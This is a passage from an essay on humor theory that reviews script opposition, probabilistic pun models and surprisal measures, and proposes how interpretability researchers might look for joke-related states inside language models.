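In 1991 Raskin and the linguist Salvatore Attardo extended the script theory into the General Theory of Verbal Humor. It describes a joke by six "knowledge resources", meaning six kinds of choice that together determine the joke. Applied to the iPhone joke, they look like this:

| Resource | What it covers | In the iPhone joke |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Exact wording and the place of the punchline | "Charged" before "battery", with "battery" last |
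| Narrative strategy | The genre, such as a riddle or a dialogue | A one-sentence crime report |
| Target | The person or group that the joke mocks | None, unless the phone counts |
| Situation | The other participants, objects and activities | An arrest and a criminal charge |
| Logical mechanism | The playful reasoning that connects the scripts | Two words with two meanings each |
| Script opposition | The clash between the scripts | A phone as an appliance and as a violent criminal |

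Attardo and Raskin rank the resources in this order, from language at the bottom to script opposition at the top. Two jokes that differ only in language should seem almost the same, and two that differ only in script opposition should seem least alike.

At least in a pun, the logical mechanism restricts the choice of target and situation. The joke still works if a laptop replaces the iPhone, but not if a toaster does, because a toaster has no battery to charge.

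Attardo tried to explain the logical mechanism of puns by Cratylism, the naive belief that words that sound the same must be related in meaning. Most speakers know the belief is false, but a pun invites them to play along. In the iPhone joke, they would pretend that anything with a battery can be guilty of battery. This explains why the resolution feels like a reason, even though it is a bad one. Krikmann finds parts of the argument impossible to follow, in particular the claim that people can use such a belief on purpose because puns are statements about language.

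Attardo and Raskin emphasise that the theory is a tool for analysis and does not model how people produce jokes in real time. Testing whether a network computes the six resources in order, layer by layer, would therefore test a claim they never made.

### Tests on people

The ranking of the resources does lead to the prediction that people will judge two jokes steadily less similar as the resource in which they differ moves up the ranking. The psychologist Willibald Ruch tested this with Attardo and Raskin in 1993. As Krikmann reports, 534 people rated the similarity of pairs of jokes on a five-point scale. The jokes came in three sets of seven, about light bulbs, blondes and a chicken crossing the road, and the texts in each set were meant to differ in one resource at a time.

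As predicted, changing the wording mattered least, then the narrative strategy, then the target. The theory ranks the other three resources, from least to most important, as situation, logical mechanism and script opposition. The ratings instead put logical mechanism lowest, followed by script opposition and situation, with no significant difference between the last two. Ruch and his colleagues considered three explanations: the ranking is wrong, the logical mechanism is still too poorly understood for a fair test, or the logical mechanism is an artefact that the theory should drop. Raskin (2023), in *The demise of the joke*, nevertheless counts the experiment as confirmation.

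Cain, Gimbel and colleagues (2024), in *Joke synonymy sensitivity among working comedians*, used a similar procedure with comedians, who have a professional interest in recognising stolen jokes that have been reworded. The comedians' ratings followed the predicted order more closely than those of the students in 1993, though the difference was not dramatic.

The choice of jokes weakens this evidence. Cain and colleagues compared the standard chicken riddle with six variants, which seem to follow the order of the resources. One replaces the chicken with a turtle, another changes the answer to "Nothing ventured, nothing gained", and a third has the chicken see "a blonde hen on the other side". The last two replace much more of the text than the turtle does, so raters who noticed only how many words had changed would partly reproduce the predicted order. Krikmann suggests another explanation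 for the 1993 results, which is that people may simply have asked themselves whether two texts were versions of the same joke. The ratings come from people comparing finished jokes at leisure, so they give no evidence on whether two scripts are active when somebody reads the punchline.

Brain recordings get closer to that moment. In 2001 Seana Coulson and Marta Kutas measured event-related potentials, the small voltage changes at the scalp that follow a word, while people read sentences with either a joke ending or an unfunny ending that was about as unexpected. In people who understood the jokes well, the two endings produced different responses, including a slow difference over the left front of the head that began about half a second after the last word. Surprise alone cannot explain this, because the endings were matched for unexpectedness. Coulson and Kutas related it to frame-shifting,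 in which a reader reorganises the information in the sentence so far around a new frame, much like a change of script. The result supports the idea that readers do extra work after the surprise. But scalp voltages do not show what the reader is representing, so they cannot confirm that there are two scripts or that the scripts are opposite.

### Tests with word vectors

Attardo has since used language technology to test his own theory. Skalicky and Attardo (2025), in *Testing humour theory using word and sentence embeddings*, started from 1,182 pairs of a pun word and the similar-sounding word it stands for, such as "comical" and "chemical". Embeddings are vectors that a network learns from text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

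cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Skalicky and Attardo reasoned that both meanings of a pun must be possible in the sentence but clash, so the two words should be less similar than words that belong together. For comparison, they paired each word with its WordNet synonyms, such as "visible" with "seeable".

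With a small sentence-embedding model, the pun pairs had an average similarity of 0.279 and the WordNet pairs 0.422. The difference was highly significant both for the pun words and for the words they stand for. With word2vec, an older model, the pun pairs averaged 0.143. Skalicky and Attardo conclude that the results tend to support incongruity theory, but note that the words were compared outside the context of a sentence.

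This is weak support because the comparison is with near-synonyms, and almost any two words are less alike than those. Showing that a pun's meanings are related and also clash would require comparing the pairs with random words that sound alike, and with pairs that fit the same sentences without being funny. The method also cannot handle the iPhone joke, because an embedding without context gives "battery" one vector for both meanings, so their similarity would be exactly 1. A transformer's residual stream suits this test better because the vector at "battery" changes with the words before it.

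Attardo made a broader argument in a 2025 keynote. According to its abstract in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum)* (Hempelmann, Rayz and colleagues, 2025), he considers language models an excellent implementation of two ideas from semantics. The first is Jost Trier's 1931 lexical field theory, in which a word gets its meaning from its relations to neighbouring words. The second is the semantic network, a web of concepts joined by associations, which Raskin, Charles Fillmore, Umberto Eco and others assumed must exist. Raskin's scripts depend on such a network because a listener has to follow a path of associations from "doctor" to "lover". Nobody could measure the length of that path in 1985. Attardo thinks parts of humor theory have become testable in a new way because language models make it possible to measure it.

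In the same abstract, Attardo calls today's models "essentially black boxes" and questions how far a black box counts as an explanation. If a model's vectors perfectly predicted which pairs of scripts people find funny, humor researchers would have replaced one thing they can't explain, the listener, with another. This doubt is compatible with Attardo's other point, since a model can supply measurements without explaining them. Interpretability researchers want the explanation as well, and whether they find it depends partly on whether the theory specifies what to look for.

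Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) used the theory to train models in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*. The models learned to write out their reasoning about New Yorker cartoons in a fixed order: describe the scene, find what is odd about it, then find the caption that makes sense of the oddity. The largest model, with 72 billion weights, picked the caption that the crowd preferred 76.1% of the time, better than non-expert humans and every other model tested. Incongruity and resolution are evidently useful headings for reasoning about humor. But the model was trained to write these steps down, so its success is not evidence that a model without such training goes through them internally.

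### What counts as an incongruity or an opposition?

Ritchie has made the most persistent objection to these theories, that nobody has defined their main terms. In the abstract of a talk, *Modelling Verbally Expressed Humour*, he wrote that no theory of humor had the detail or rigour a computer model requires. Ten years later, in *Variants of Incongruity Resolution*, he still found "incongruity" and "resolution" so unclear that several different theories could share one name.

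His 1999 paper illustrates the effect of the vagueness with a riddle: "Why did the cookie cry? Because its mother had been a wafer so long." One researcher took "wafer" to be the incongruity and "away for" the resolution. Two others reported that most people hear "away for" first, which reverses the order. A third analysis found three incongruities: a cookie that cries, a cookie that has a mother, and the surprising answer. Because the theory allows all three analyses, a researcher cannot use it to decide at which word to look for the incongruity.

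Ritchie separates several relations that authors tend to lump together as incongruity. When a joke's setup has an obvious reading and a hidden one, the punchline may conflict with the obvious reading, it may fit the hidden one, the two readings may contrast, and the hidden reading may be absurd or taboo in itself. Raskin's script opposition is mainly the contrast between the readings. But some jokes seem to work without it, such as "Why do birds fly south in winter? It's too far to walk." The answer shows that the question could have been about flying instead of about going south, and Ritchie sees no significant contrast between those two questions.

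He also points out that most of the process would be the same in an ordinary misunderstanding. Somebody picks the obvious reading of a remark, hears something that doesn't fit, and goes back to find the right reading, usually without anybody laughing. A joke must differ in the last step, where the listener registers the right sort of contrast or absurdity, but neither Suls nor Raskin defines that sort. The same objection applies to interpretability, because a circuit that switches from one reading to another might handle ambiguity and have nothing in particular to do with humor.

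Defenders of the theory have tried to supply definitions. Attardo conceded in 1997 that local antonymy is circular because it refers to the humorous purpose of the text. As Krikmann describes it, he replaced the opposition with two measurable requirements, that the second script be hard to access and highly informative. He drew partly on Giora (1991), in *Cognitive aspect of Joke*, who traced the surprise in jokes mainly to ambiguous meaning. A later book chapter, *Incongruity and resolution*, defines incongruity as a violation of expectations. Definitions like these are easier to apply to a language model, which calculates how likely each possible next word is, and probabilistic theories express them as numbers such as surprisal. But Ritchie observes that Attardo's version describes how obvious each reading is and how it conflicts with the punchline, and no longer requires the two readings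 to contrast with each other. In Raskin's theory, that contrast was meant to separate jokes from other ambiguous texts.

Raskin maintains that his theory is falsifiable. He reports that he described what a counterexample would look like, searched for one and never found it. He also limits the claim to short verbal jokes and accepts that his terms are less exact when applied to other humor. A meme, for example, has no text for at least one of the scripts and no punchline to trigger a switch. But Aharoni, in *The two scripts theory*, argues that most jokes have to be forced to fit the formula, and Krikmann finds that in Raskin's later chapters "script" becomes so broad that "theme" or "motif" would serve as well. With terms this flexible, the failure to find a counterexample is little evidence for the theory. A search inside a model would be stricter, because researchers would have to name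 the two scripts and say what counts as detecting them before they looked.

Tom Veatch, a linguist with a rival theory, makes another criticism in *Raskin's theory of verbal humor*. He notes that opposed pairs like death and life or obscene and decent all have moral and emotional content. If that content is essential to humor, a model would need to represent that something is wrong as well as that two scripts differ. The iPhone joke doesn't show whether it is essential, because the joke's scripts differ both in kind (a machine and a person) and morally (a harmless object and a violent crime).

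### Cause or by-product

In 2004 the computer scientist Tony Veale questioned whether incongruity causes humor. On the standard account, a mismatch forces the listener to give up one reading and look for another. Veale argued that listeners actively look for a humorous interpretation and help to construct it, often when a serious one is available, and that the incongruity may be a by-product of that effort.

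Veale's argument is strongest for conversation, where friends can turn almost any remark into a joke. It is weaker for short jokes that strangers retell, because the text has to work without much goodwill from the listener. Veale seems to recognise this difference, writing in his keynote abstract in the 2025 workshop proceedings that such jokes need an effective logical mechanism that "snaps shut on an audience like a mouse in ...".

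Researchers cannot easily test whether the mismatch causes people's amusement, because nobody can remove a listener's sense of mismatch and leave everything else in place. They can attempt a similar test on a language model by looking for activations that represent the mismatch and removing them (ablation). The standard account predicts that the model would then stop treating the text as a joke, but if Veale is right, it might continue to do so.

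### The internal states that the theory predicts

We can derive predictions about neural networks from what Raskin and Attardo say a joke requires, though neither made any himself. If a model understands a joke the way the theory describes, its activations should contain both readings, a change at the trigger that brings in the second, and a representation of how the two connect.

The positions of these states depend on the joke, and two terms from Attardo's work help locate them. The connector is the ambiguous expression that fits both readings, and the disjunctor is the element that forces the switch. In the iPhone joke, "battery" is both. In another joke, someone asks, "Do you believe in clubs for young men?" and gets the reply, "Only when kindness fails." Here "clubs" is the connector, and the disjunctor comes several words later. In Italian and American collections, Attardo and his colleagues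 found more verbal jokes with a separate disjunctor than with one that coincides with the connector.

| Predicted state | iPhone joke | Clubs joke |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings | "Battery" as a phone part and as a crime | "Clubs" as associations and as weapons |
| Change at the trigger | The phone-part reading becomes stronger at "battery" | The weapon reading appears at "kindness fails" |
| Connection | "Battery" linked to both "iPhone" and "arrested" | The answer linked back to "clubs" |

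The clubs joke tests the trigger better than the iPhone joke does. A transformer can't revise the vectors at "clubs" after it has read the answer, so the weapon reading would have to appear at the later words. If a probe detected it there, but not after an ordinary answer such as "Only if they are free", the joke's answer must have introduced it. In the iPhone joke, "iPhone" suggests one script and "arrested" the other before the last word, so a probe that found both at "battery" might be detecting information carried over from those earlier words.

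The connection between the two scripts is the hardest state to specify. The theory requires a state that depends on one expression fitting both scripts and on the scripts being opposite. Representing phone parts and crimes at the same position is not enough, because a model could represent them as two unrelated topics, as it might in a news report about a stolen phone. The connection could be a single feature that responds to double meanings of any kind, or attention heads that bring information from both "iPhone" and "arrested" to "battery". The theory gives no reason to expect one over the other. Raskin's joking mode suggests a further state, a general signal that the text is not serious, which should be present from the beginning if the model expects a joke.

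The theory also leaves open what happens to the first reading. Attardo discusses the French linguist Pierre Guiraud, who thought that the two meanings might be unrelated, that they might coexist, or that either might influence the other. Attardo thinks that in the best puns, the meanings stay in a difficult balance or the secondary one adds something to the whole. In a model, the two readings could be similarly strong at the punchline, or one could be strong and the other weak. A researcher who found only the crime reading after "battery" could not tell from the theory whether the model had missed the joke or had already used and dropped the other reading.

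The theory also leaves gaps in the computation. It sets no minimum strength for the second reading and does not distinguish a script that a model stores as one feature from one spread over thousands. Most importantly, it gives no procedure for the search that leads from an absent doctor to a lover. Linguists had described two readings, a trigger and a connection by 1985. Finding exactly those states in a model would therefore support Raskin, but for Yudkowsky's claim it would probably not count as a pattern unknown in 2006. If language models have a new mechanism for understanding jokes, it is more likely to be in the search, but the theory doesn't specify what researchers should look for there.

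## Probabilistic theories: funniness as ambiguity, distinctiveness and surprise

Raskin's two conditions classify a text as either humorous or not, while probabilistic theories treat humor as a matter of degree. In these theories, reading is a kind of inference in which each word makes some meanings of a sentence more probable and others less. These probabilities help determine how funny the sentence is.

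The most detailed theory of this kind is about puns. Kao, Levy and Goodman presented a first version in *The Funny Thing About Incongruity* (2013) and tested it on more sentences in *A Computational Model of Linguistic Humor in Puns* (2016). One of their examples is "The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out." The reader sees "hare" but also thinks of "hair", and the sentence fits both meanings because magicians work with hares and angry people pull their hair out.

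### From words to meanings

The model starts from a simplified story about how a sentence comes about:

1. The sentence has a topic, m. For a pun, the only candidates are the two meanings of the ambiguous word, here hare and hair.
2. Each content word is either topical or noise, with equal probability.
3. Topical words come from a distribution that favors words related to m, so "magician" is more likely if the topic is hare. Noise words turn up as often as they do in English generally.

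The reader sees only the words and has to work backwards. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each topic:

P(m | words) ∝ P(m) × Πᵢ [P(wᵢ) + P(wᵢ | m)]

Here P(m) is how common the meaning is in general, P(wᵢ) is how common the i-th word is, and P(wᵢ | m) is the probability of that word if it is topical. The bracket adds up the two ways in which the word could have got into the sentence. The same reasoning gives the probability that a word is topical, assuming a particular m:

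P(wᵢ is topical | m) = P(wᵢ | m) / [P(wᵢ) + P(wᵢ | m)]

Kao and colleagues derive two measures from this. Ambiguity is the entropy of the probabilities of the topics:

ambiguity = −Σₘ P(m | words) log P(m | words)

It is zero when the reader is certain of one meaning and highest when both are equally probable. But "I went to the bank" is ambiguous without being funny, so the model needs a second measure. Distinctiveness compares the sets of words that support each meaning. If F₁ is the probability distribution over possible sets of topical words given the first meaning, and F₂ is the same for the second, then

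distinctiveness = D(F₁‖F₂) + D(F₂‖F₁)

where D(F₁‖F₂) = Σ F₁ log(F₁/F₂) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so the model adds both directions.

### The iPhone joke in numbers

Kao and colleagues built the model for words that sound alike, but it also works for "battery" if we name the two meanings separately. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a word related to a meaning is four times as likely as usual when that meaning is the topic, and an unrelated word is a quarter as likely. The probability of being topical is then 0.8 for a related word, 0.2 for an unrelated word and 0.5 for a neutral word. Suppose also that "dangerous" is neutral for phone parts, since batteries sometimes catch fire.

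| Word | Probability of being topical if "battery" is the phone part | Probability of being topical if "battery" is the crime | Contribution to distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 bits |
| iPhone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 bits |
| arrested | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 bits |
| charged | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 bits |

The contributions add up to 5.4 bits. Nearly all of this comes from "iPhone" and "arrested", which support different readings, while "charged" adds nothing because it fits both.

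In the ambiguity calculation, "iPhone" and "arrested" cancel out, "charged" favors neither meaning, and "dangerous" favors the crime by 2.5 to 1. If "battery" means the phone part 2.5 times as often as the crime, the two readings each have a probability of 0.5, and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two meanings. In a plain sentence about a man who punched his neighbour and faces a charge of battery, the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.02, which gives an entropy of about 0.14 bits.

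The plain sentence could still score high on distinctiveness. A word that is topical with probability 0.8 under one meaning and 0.2 under the other contributes 2.4 bits whichever meaning it supports, so three words that all point to the crime would give 7.2 bits, more than the joke. Distinctiveness measures how much the two sets of supporting words differ, and they also differ when one of them is almost empty. The scores Kao and colleagues calculated for real sentences show the same effect. The ambiguity scores are apparently in natural-log units, where an even split gives 0.693, and funniness is relative to each rater's average.

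| Sentence | Ambiguity | Distinctiveness | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At an emotional wedding, even the cake is "in tiers" | 0.333 | 3.424 | 1.541 |
| At an emotional wedding, even the mother-in-law is "in tiers" | 0.693 | 2.916 | 0.057 |
| "Boxes are stacked in tiers in the warehouse." | 0.018 | 3.203 | −0.560 |
| "Tears ran down her cheeks as she watched a sad movie." | 0.000 | 4.397 | −0.569 |

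The least funny sentence has the highest distinctiveness, and the mother-in-law example has the highest possible ambiguity but isn't much of a joke. Only the cake example scores fairly high on both measures.

### Separating puns from other sentences, and good puns from bad

The 2013 test used 235 sentences. Sixty-five were puns, and 130 were ordinary sentences containing the same ambiguous words or their sound-alikes. The other 40 were "de-punned" sentences, in which an assistant who did not know the hypothesis had replaced one word of a pun, for example turning the magician into a professor. Text collections had too little data on how often the relevant words occur together, so 200 people rated how closely 1,460 pairs of words were related. The researchers converted these ratings into probabilities. To measure funniness, 100 people also rated how funny the sentences were.

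Ambiguity and distinctiveness both predicted funniness, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.21. Together they explained about 14.5% of the variation. This is modest, especially since the sentences included non-jokes, so a measure could do well merely by separating the puns from the rest.

The 2016 article, which used 435 sentences, also compared the puns with each other. According to the summary in Linglib, a code library of findings in linguistics, puns scored higher than other sentences on both ambiguity (t = 7.89) and distinctiveness (t = 6.11). Among the puns, distinctiveness predicted funniness, but ambiguity had almost no correlation with it (r = 0.03). He, Peng and Liang (2019) reanalysed 141 of these puns in *Pun Generation with Surprise* and found a rank correlation with funniness of 0.27 for distinctiveness and 0.00 for ambiguity. They then collected ratings for 33 different puns and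 estimated relatedness from text instead of asking people. The correlations were 0.41 for distinctiveness and 0.00 for ambiguity.

Puns thus seem to need ambiguity between two plausible meanings, but balancing those meanings more evenly doesn't make a pun funnier. Giving each meaning its own supporting words might make it funnier, but the evidence is only correlational. Writers who clearly support both meanings may also be better at writing jokes in other ways.

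The model also ignores word order. Kao and colleagues give the example of actors who made one great movie after another and "were on a role". People found it funny, but it scored low because the model does not represent the idiom "on a roll". Similarly, in the iPhone joke, it does not represent "charged with" as a legal phrase. Two other omissions matter for a comparison with Raskin. The model has no term for how the two meanings contrast, and hares are not obviously the opposite of hair. It also needs the two candidate meanings as input. In the joke about the doctor's wife, no single word means both "patient" and "lover", so the model has no pair of meanings to use.

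### Surprise at the next word

Language models take word order into account when they predict the next word. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a model gives "battery" a probability of 1/16, the word's surprisal is 4 bits.

He and colleagues use a relative version of this. Someone who has swallowed food coloring feels that they have "dyed a little inside". Looking only at the nearest words, one expects "died". Looking at the whole text, "dyed" makes sense because of the food coloring. For any context, He and colleagues define

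S(context) = −log [p(pun word | context) / p(alternative word | context)]

They calculate S once from the two words on either side of the pun word (S_local) and once from the entire text (S_global). Their measure is S_local / S_global, or −1 if either value is negative. It is high when the pun word seems out of place locally but much less so in the wider context.

They compared local-global surprisal with Kao's two measures using their own ratings. It did about as well as ambiguity at separating puns from ordinary sentences (rank correlations with funniness of 0.46 and 0.40). It was the only measure to separate puns from versions in which the expected word replaced the pun word, such as "divine intervention" for a cow's "bovine intervention". Both versions suggest the same two meanings, so ambiguity hardly changes, but the replacement removes the surprise. Among the puns alone, however, local-global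 surprisal did not correlate significantly with funniness in either dataset.

He and colleagues also used the principle to generate puns. To pun on "hair" and "hare", their program finds a sentence with "hair" near the end, replaces it with "hare", and changes the first noun to something related to hares. One output described a greyhound that stopped to get "a hare cut". Human judges counted 31% of the program's outputs as successful puns, compared with 9% for an earlier neural system.

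The iPhone joke follows the same pattern. "Charged with" comes right before the last word and favors the crime, while "iPhone" comes six words earlier and favors the phone part. But the formula cannot measure this because both meanings share a spelling, so the ratio of probabilities is always 1 and its logarithm is 0.

In *Uncertainty and Surprisal Jointly Deliver the Punchline* (2021), Yubo Xie, Junze Li and Pearl Pu used a method that doesn't require two spellings. They gave the language model GPT-2 a joke's setup followed by its punchline and calculated two averages over the words of the punchline. Uncertainty is the average entropy of the model's predictions before each word, and surprisal is the average negative log probability the model assigned to the actual words. These two numbers separated jokes from non-jokes better than earlier measures.

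Their uncertainty concerns words, so it differs from Kao's ambiguity, which concerns meanings. After "The man was arrested and charged with", a model may divide its probability among "assault", "theft" and "fraud", so its uncertainty about the word is high even though all three fit the same reading. It may also give "battery" nearly all the probability without resolving which meaning is intended. Researchers can calculate uncertainty about words from a model's output, but they have to look for uncertainty about meanings inside the model, where it may not exist.

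High surprisal is also cheap. "Charged with banana" would surprise a model more than any pun. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, try to exclude this kind of noise by requiring that the rest of the text support the surprising choice. They measure quality by the mutual information

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about a writer's choice without knowledge of the constraints set by character, plot, wording and theme, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once a reader knows them. "Battery" fits the idea well, since it is an odd end to a story about a phone until one sees that phones have batteries. Zou and Xu go further and argue that strict enough constraints automatically make the right choice a surprising one. That doesn't follow, because a text can constrain a choice tightly and make it obvious. Their test also did not use jokes. They took 20 literary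 passages and compared each with a deliberately worsened version, and the original had the higher mutual information every time.

### Surprise on stage

All these measures treat a joke as written text. In *Timing is Everything*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of the words and the delivery in 828 televised Chinese stand-up performances. They measured surprise as the distance between the embeddings of consecutive sentences (1 minus their cosine similarity), and appreciation as the share of possible votes that the live audience gave the performer.

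The average length of a comedian's pauses correlated with the vote at 0.36, after adjusting for the length of the performance. The distance between the most distant pair of sentences in a set correlated with the vote at only 0.10. Comedians also paused longer before the most distant fifth of their sentences (1.37 seconds) than before the least distant fifth (1.01 seconds), and this difference was larger among the top performers. Ma and colleagues suggest that a pause gives the audience time to form expectations and then resolve the surprise quickly. They draw on an earlier proposal that people enjoy correcting a wrong prediction faster than they expected to. *A Complexity Science Account of Humor* offers some support for the role of speed. Across 50 written puns, people moved on sooner from the funnier ones. But that time included deciding how funny the pun was, which may be easier for a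 good one.

Audience laughter could also explain the stand-up results. Comedians stop talking while the audience laughs, and the study measured pauses as gaps between stretches of transcribed speech, so the pauses probably include laughter. In that case, being funnier would cause the longer pauses. Comedians also often change the subject after a laugh, which would put a long pause right before a sentence distant from the previous one. Ma and colleagues mention audience feedback as one possible cause and say that only an experiment could settle the question. They also did not use surprisal, so the low correlation for sentence distance is little evidence about the measures that He and Xie proposed. If timing does matter, part of what makes people laugh is missing from the written text, and a language model's activations could not reflect it.

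### Four metrics that failed to predict funniness

De Ponte (2026), in *Jokes Aside*, tested written jokes more directly and found nothing. The four metrics adapt Ritchie's analysis of the relations between a joke's readings to embeddings. In "I like my ice like I like my dreams, crushed", they are:

- Obviousness, the similarity between "ice" and "crushed".
- Compatibility, the similarity between "dreams" and "crushed".
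- Symmetry, the difference between those two similarities, which should be small.
- Comparison, the similarity between crushed ice and crushed dreams, which should also be small.

On 521 jokes of this form, the best classifier trained on the metrics predicted the rating correctly 57.1% of the time. An earlier system by Winters and colleagues, based largely on word frequencies and a dictionary database, had reached 61.5%. A regression on all four metrics explained none of the variation. Results were no better for 1,895 puns or for 263 jokes from Reddit, which De Ponte grouped into five classes by their votes. The best accuracy on the Reddit jokes was 41.8%, compared with about 40% for always guessing the most common class.

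De Ponte noticed that the highest-rated jokes had symmetry values near zero, and concluded that symmetry may be necessary but not sufficient for a very good joke. But this pattern could easily be due to chance, because only 14 of the Reddit jokes were in the top two classes. If values near zero are common and extreme ones rare, a group that small will contain few extreme values even if symmetry is unrelated to quality.

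The null result counts mostly against the metrics rather than the theory, for three reasons. The first is that some of the metrics hardly involve the joke. For each of the 1,895 puns, a language model wrote a serious sentence for each meaning, such as one about a glazier installing a pane. Obviousness and compatibility then compared "pane" or "pain" with its own serious sentence. Obviousness, compatibility and symmetry would therefore stay the same if the pun were badly written. Only the comparison metric used the text of the pun.

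The second reason is that Kao's model predicts part of the null result. Symmetry measures whether both readings fit equally well, which is close to ambiguity, and ambiguity does not predict which puns are funnier. Distinctiveness does predict this, but none of De Ponte's metrics measures it. The closest is Comparison, which measures how far apart the readings are, as Skalicky and Attardo did with pairs of pun words, but not whether different words support them.

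Third, embeddings can contain information about funniness that a cosine misses. *Duluth at SemEval-2020 Task 7* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that rates news headlines in which someone has replaced a word to make them funny, such as one about what would happen if donkeys had as much influence as economists. The network received the vector of the new word together with the vector of the original word or of the gap, and it learned from human ratings how to compare the two. Its predictions reached a rank correlation of 0.425 with the ratings. This doesn't establish that incongruity makes the headlines funny, because the network may have learned that donkeys are funny in any headline. Distance alone doesn't seem to be enough either. In a headline about kidnapped schoolgirls reunited with their families, raters gave 1.8 points out of 3 when "smartphones" replaced "families"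 and none when "cats" did, though both words are far from "families".

The null result makes it less likely that distances between off-the-shelf embeddings can measure incongruity. The theory itself would have a problem if someone calculated distinctiveness properly, using a modern language model instead of word ratings, and still found no correlation with funniness across thousands of puns.

### Quantities to look for inside a model

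Kao and colleagues describe what a reader infers, but not how a brain or a network might carry out the inference. But if a language model judges puns the way they describe, researchers should be able to find three things.

One is a quantity in the activations that tracks ambiguity. At "battery" or later, it should rise as the two readings approach equal probability and fall as either takes over. Finding a phone-part feature and a crime feature active together would not be enough, because the activations must also represent how evenly the two readings are balanced. The quantity should also be high for ambiguous sentences that aren't jokes, such as "I went to the bank", because a quantity that responds only to jokes is not measuring ambiguity.

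Distinctiveness will probably be harder to locate, because it depends on where the evidence for each reading came from. One attention head at "battery" might bring in information from "iPhone" and strengthen the phone reading, while another brings in information from "arrested" and strengthens the crime reading. Replacing "iPhone" with "burglar" should then weaken only the first path. But these paths only supply the two readings. For distinctiveness to affect the model's output about the joke, a later component has to detect that the readings are supported by different words, and the vector at "battery" may not preserve that information.

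A representation of surprisal would be weaker evidence, because a network trained to predict the next word is likely to track how predictable the text is whether or not it understands jokes. Entropy and divergence date from the mid-twentieth century, so none of these quantities would count as new under Yudkowsky's rules, even if the network represented them in a strange form.

The third thing is a judgment of funniness that depends on both ambiguity and distinctiveness. Researchers could ask the model to rate sentences from 1 to 7 and use steering to change each quantity. Kao's 2013 regression added the two together, but the scores for the wedding and the sad movie suggest that distinctiveness should matter only when the sentence is ambiguous. Raising distinctiveness in the sentence about the man who punched his neighbour should therefore have little effect on the rating. In the iPhone joke,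 removing the ambiguity should make the rating fall sharply. Small changes in the balance between the joke's two readings should barely affect the rating, while weakening the separate support for each reading should lower it.

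## Theories of belief correction, harmless violation and social purpose

Some texts have two good readings but are seldom funny. The answer to the crossword clue "Pop star" can be "nova", a star that suddenly flares up. Solvers who were thinking of singers may feel clever, but they seldom laugh. Several theories of humor therefore include a further condition. Depending on the theory, the listener must also discover a mistake, see something wrong that does no harm, or belong to the right audience.

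### Amusement as a reward for finding a mistake

*Inside Jokes* (2011), by Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams, starts from the fact that people constantly guess at what they haven't been told. Some of these guesses are wrong, and checking them takes effort. Amir's tribute to Dennett, *In Memoriam* (2025), summarises the book as arguing that natural selection had to "bribe the brain with pleasure" to get the checking done. Amusement is that pleasure, and comedians have learned to trigger it on purpose.

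Greengross and Mankoff (2012), in *Inside "Inside Jokes"*, a review of the book, list its five conditions for humor:

1. A belief is active in a "mental space", a region of working memory where a person pieces together what is going on.
2. The belief got there covertly, without the person noticing.
3. The person is committed to it, meaning that they treat it as true.
4. The person discovers that it is false.
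5. The discovery brings no strong negative emotion.

The second condition rules out ordinary surprises. Another review, the Washington Examiner's *Hee Hee=MC2*, gives the example of someone who plans a meeting in Fred's office because Fred is away, and then finds him at his desk. Nobody can miss that contradiction, so people need no reward for spotting it. The comedian Steven Wright sets up a hidden contradiction when he says he isn't afraid of heights, he's afraid of widths. Listeners assume, without noticing, that "heights" means high places, until they hear "widths" and realize he was talking about a dimension. The joke about the doctor's wife works the same way, since listeners assume the visitor wants treatment until she invites him in.

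The false belief is hard to find in the iPhone joke. Readers can't have taken the suspect for a person, because "iPhone" comes before "arrested". They may assume that "charged" refers to a crime, but "battery" adds a second meaning without refuting the first, since battery is a crime. "Dangerous" could make them think of a phone that catches fire, but they would have to drop this idea at "arrested", before the punchline. The best candidate is the assumption that the writer had no particular reason to choose a phone, which "battery" does correct. But readers may not have thought about the reason at all, in which case they had no false belief to correct.

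Greengross and Mankoff object that Hurley, Dennett and Adams judge their own theory in their book and find a covert belief in every joke they analyse, much as incongruity theorists always find an incongruity. A fair test would need rules that independent judges could apply with similar results, and one of the book's examples suggests that the theory is far from having them. A woman forgets to stop at a cash machine before going shopping. In one version, a friend asks her where the nearest machine is, and she remembers. In the other, she searches for her receipt to check her balance, can't find it, and realises that she never went. According to the book, only the second version is funny, because the search activates her false belief that she has been to the machine. Greengross and Mankoff don't see why the first version would not activate the same belief, and they doubt that the second is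 funny at all.

They also give counterexamples in both directions. The crossword clue leads solvers into a false belief without making them laugh. So does the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs ten cents, and they aren't amused to learn that it costs five. People also laugh when they believe nothing false, as when they watch a *Seinfeld* episode they have seen many times or hear someone say "nice weather" in the rain. Defenders could reply that viewers slip back into the old assumption each time they watch. That doesn't explain the weather remark, because the listener can see the rain all along.

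The theory explains jokes with a misleading setup well, but the iPhone joke may not be one of them. It also has an advantage for interpretability because it describes a sequence of events in which a belief forms, has some influence, and is given up.

### Wrong and harmless at the same time

Benign violation theory concerns how people judge a situation, whether or not they were mistaken about it. McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, propose that people find something funny if they see it as both a violation and benign at the same time. A violation is anything that threatens their sense of how the world ought to be. It can seem benign because another norm permits it, because they care little about the norm it breaks, or because it feels distant. The idea builds on Tom Veatch's work.

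McGraw and Warren tested the theory on moral violations, which psychologists had mostly associated with disgust. Their five studies used short stories, some deliberately revolting.

| Study | Comparison | People | Laughed or felt amused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four stories with a moral violation, and the same stories without it | 66 | 44% and 5% |
| 2 | A son snorts his father's ashes, or buries them | 73 | 32% and 8% |
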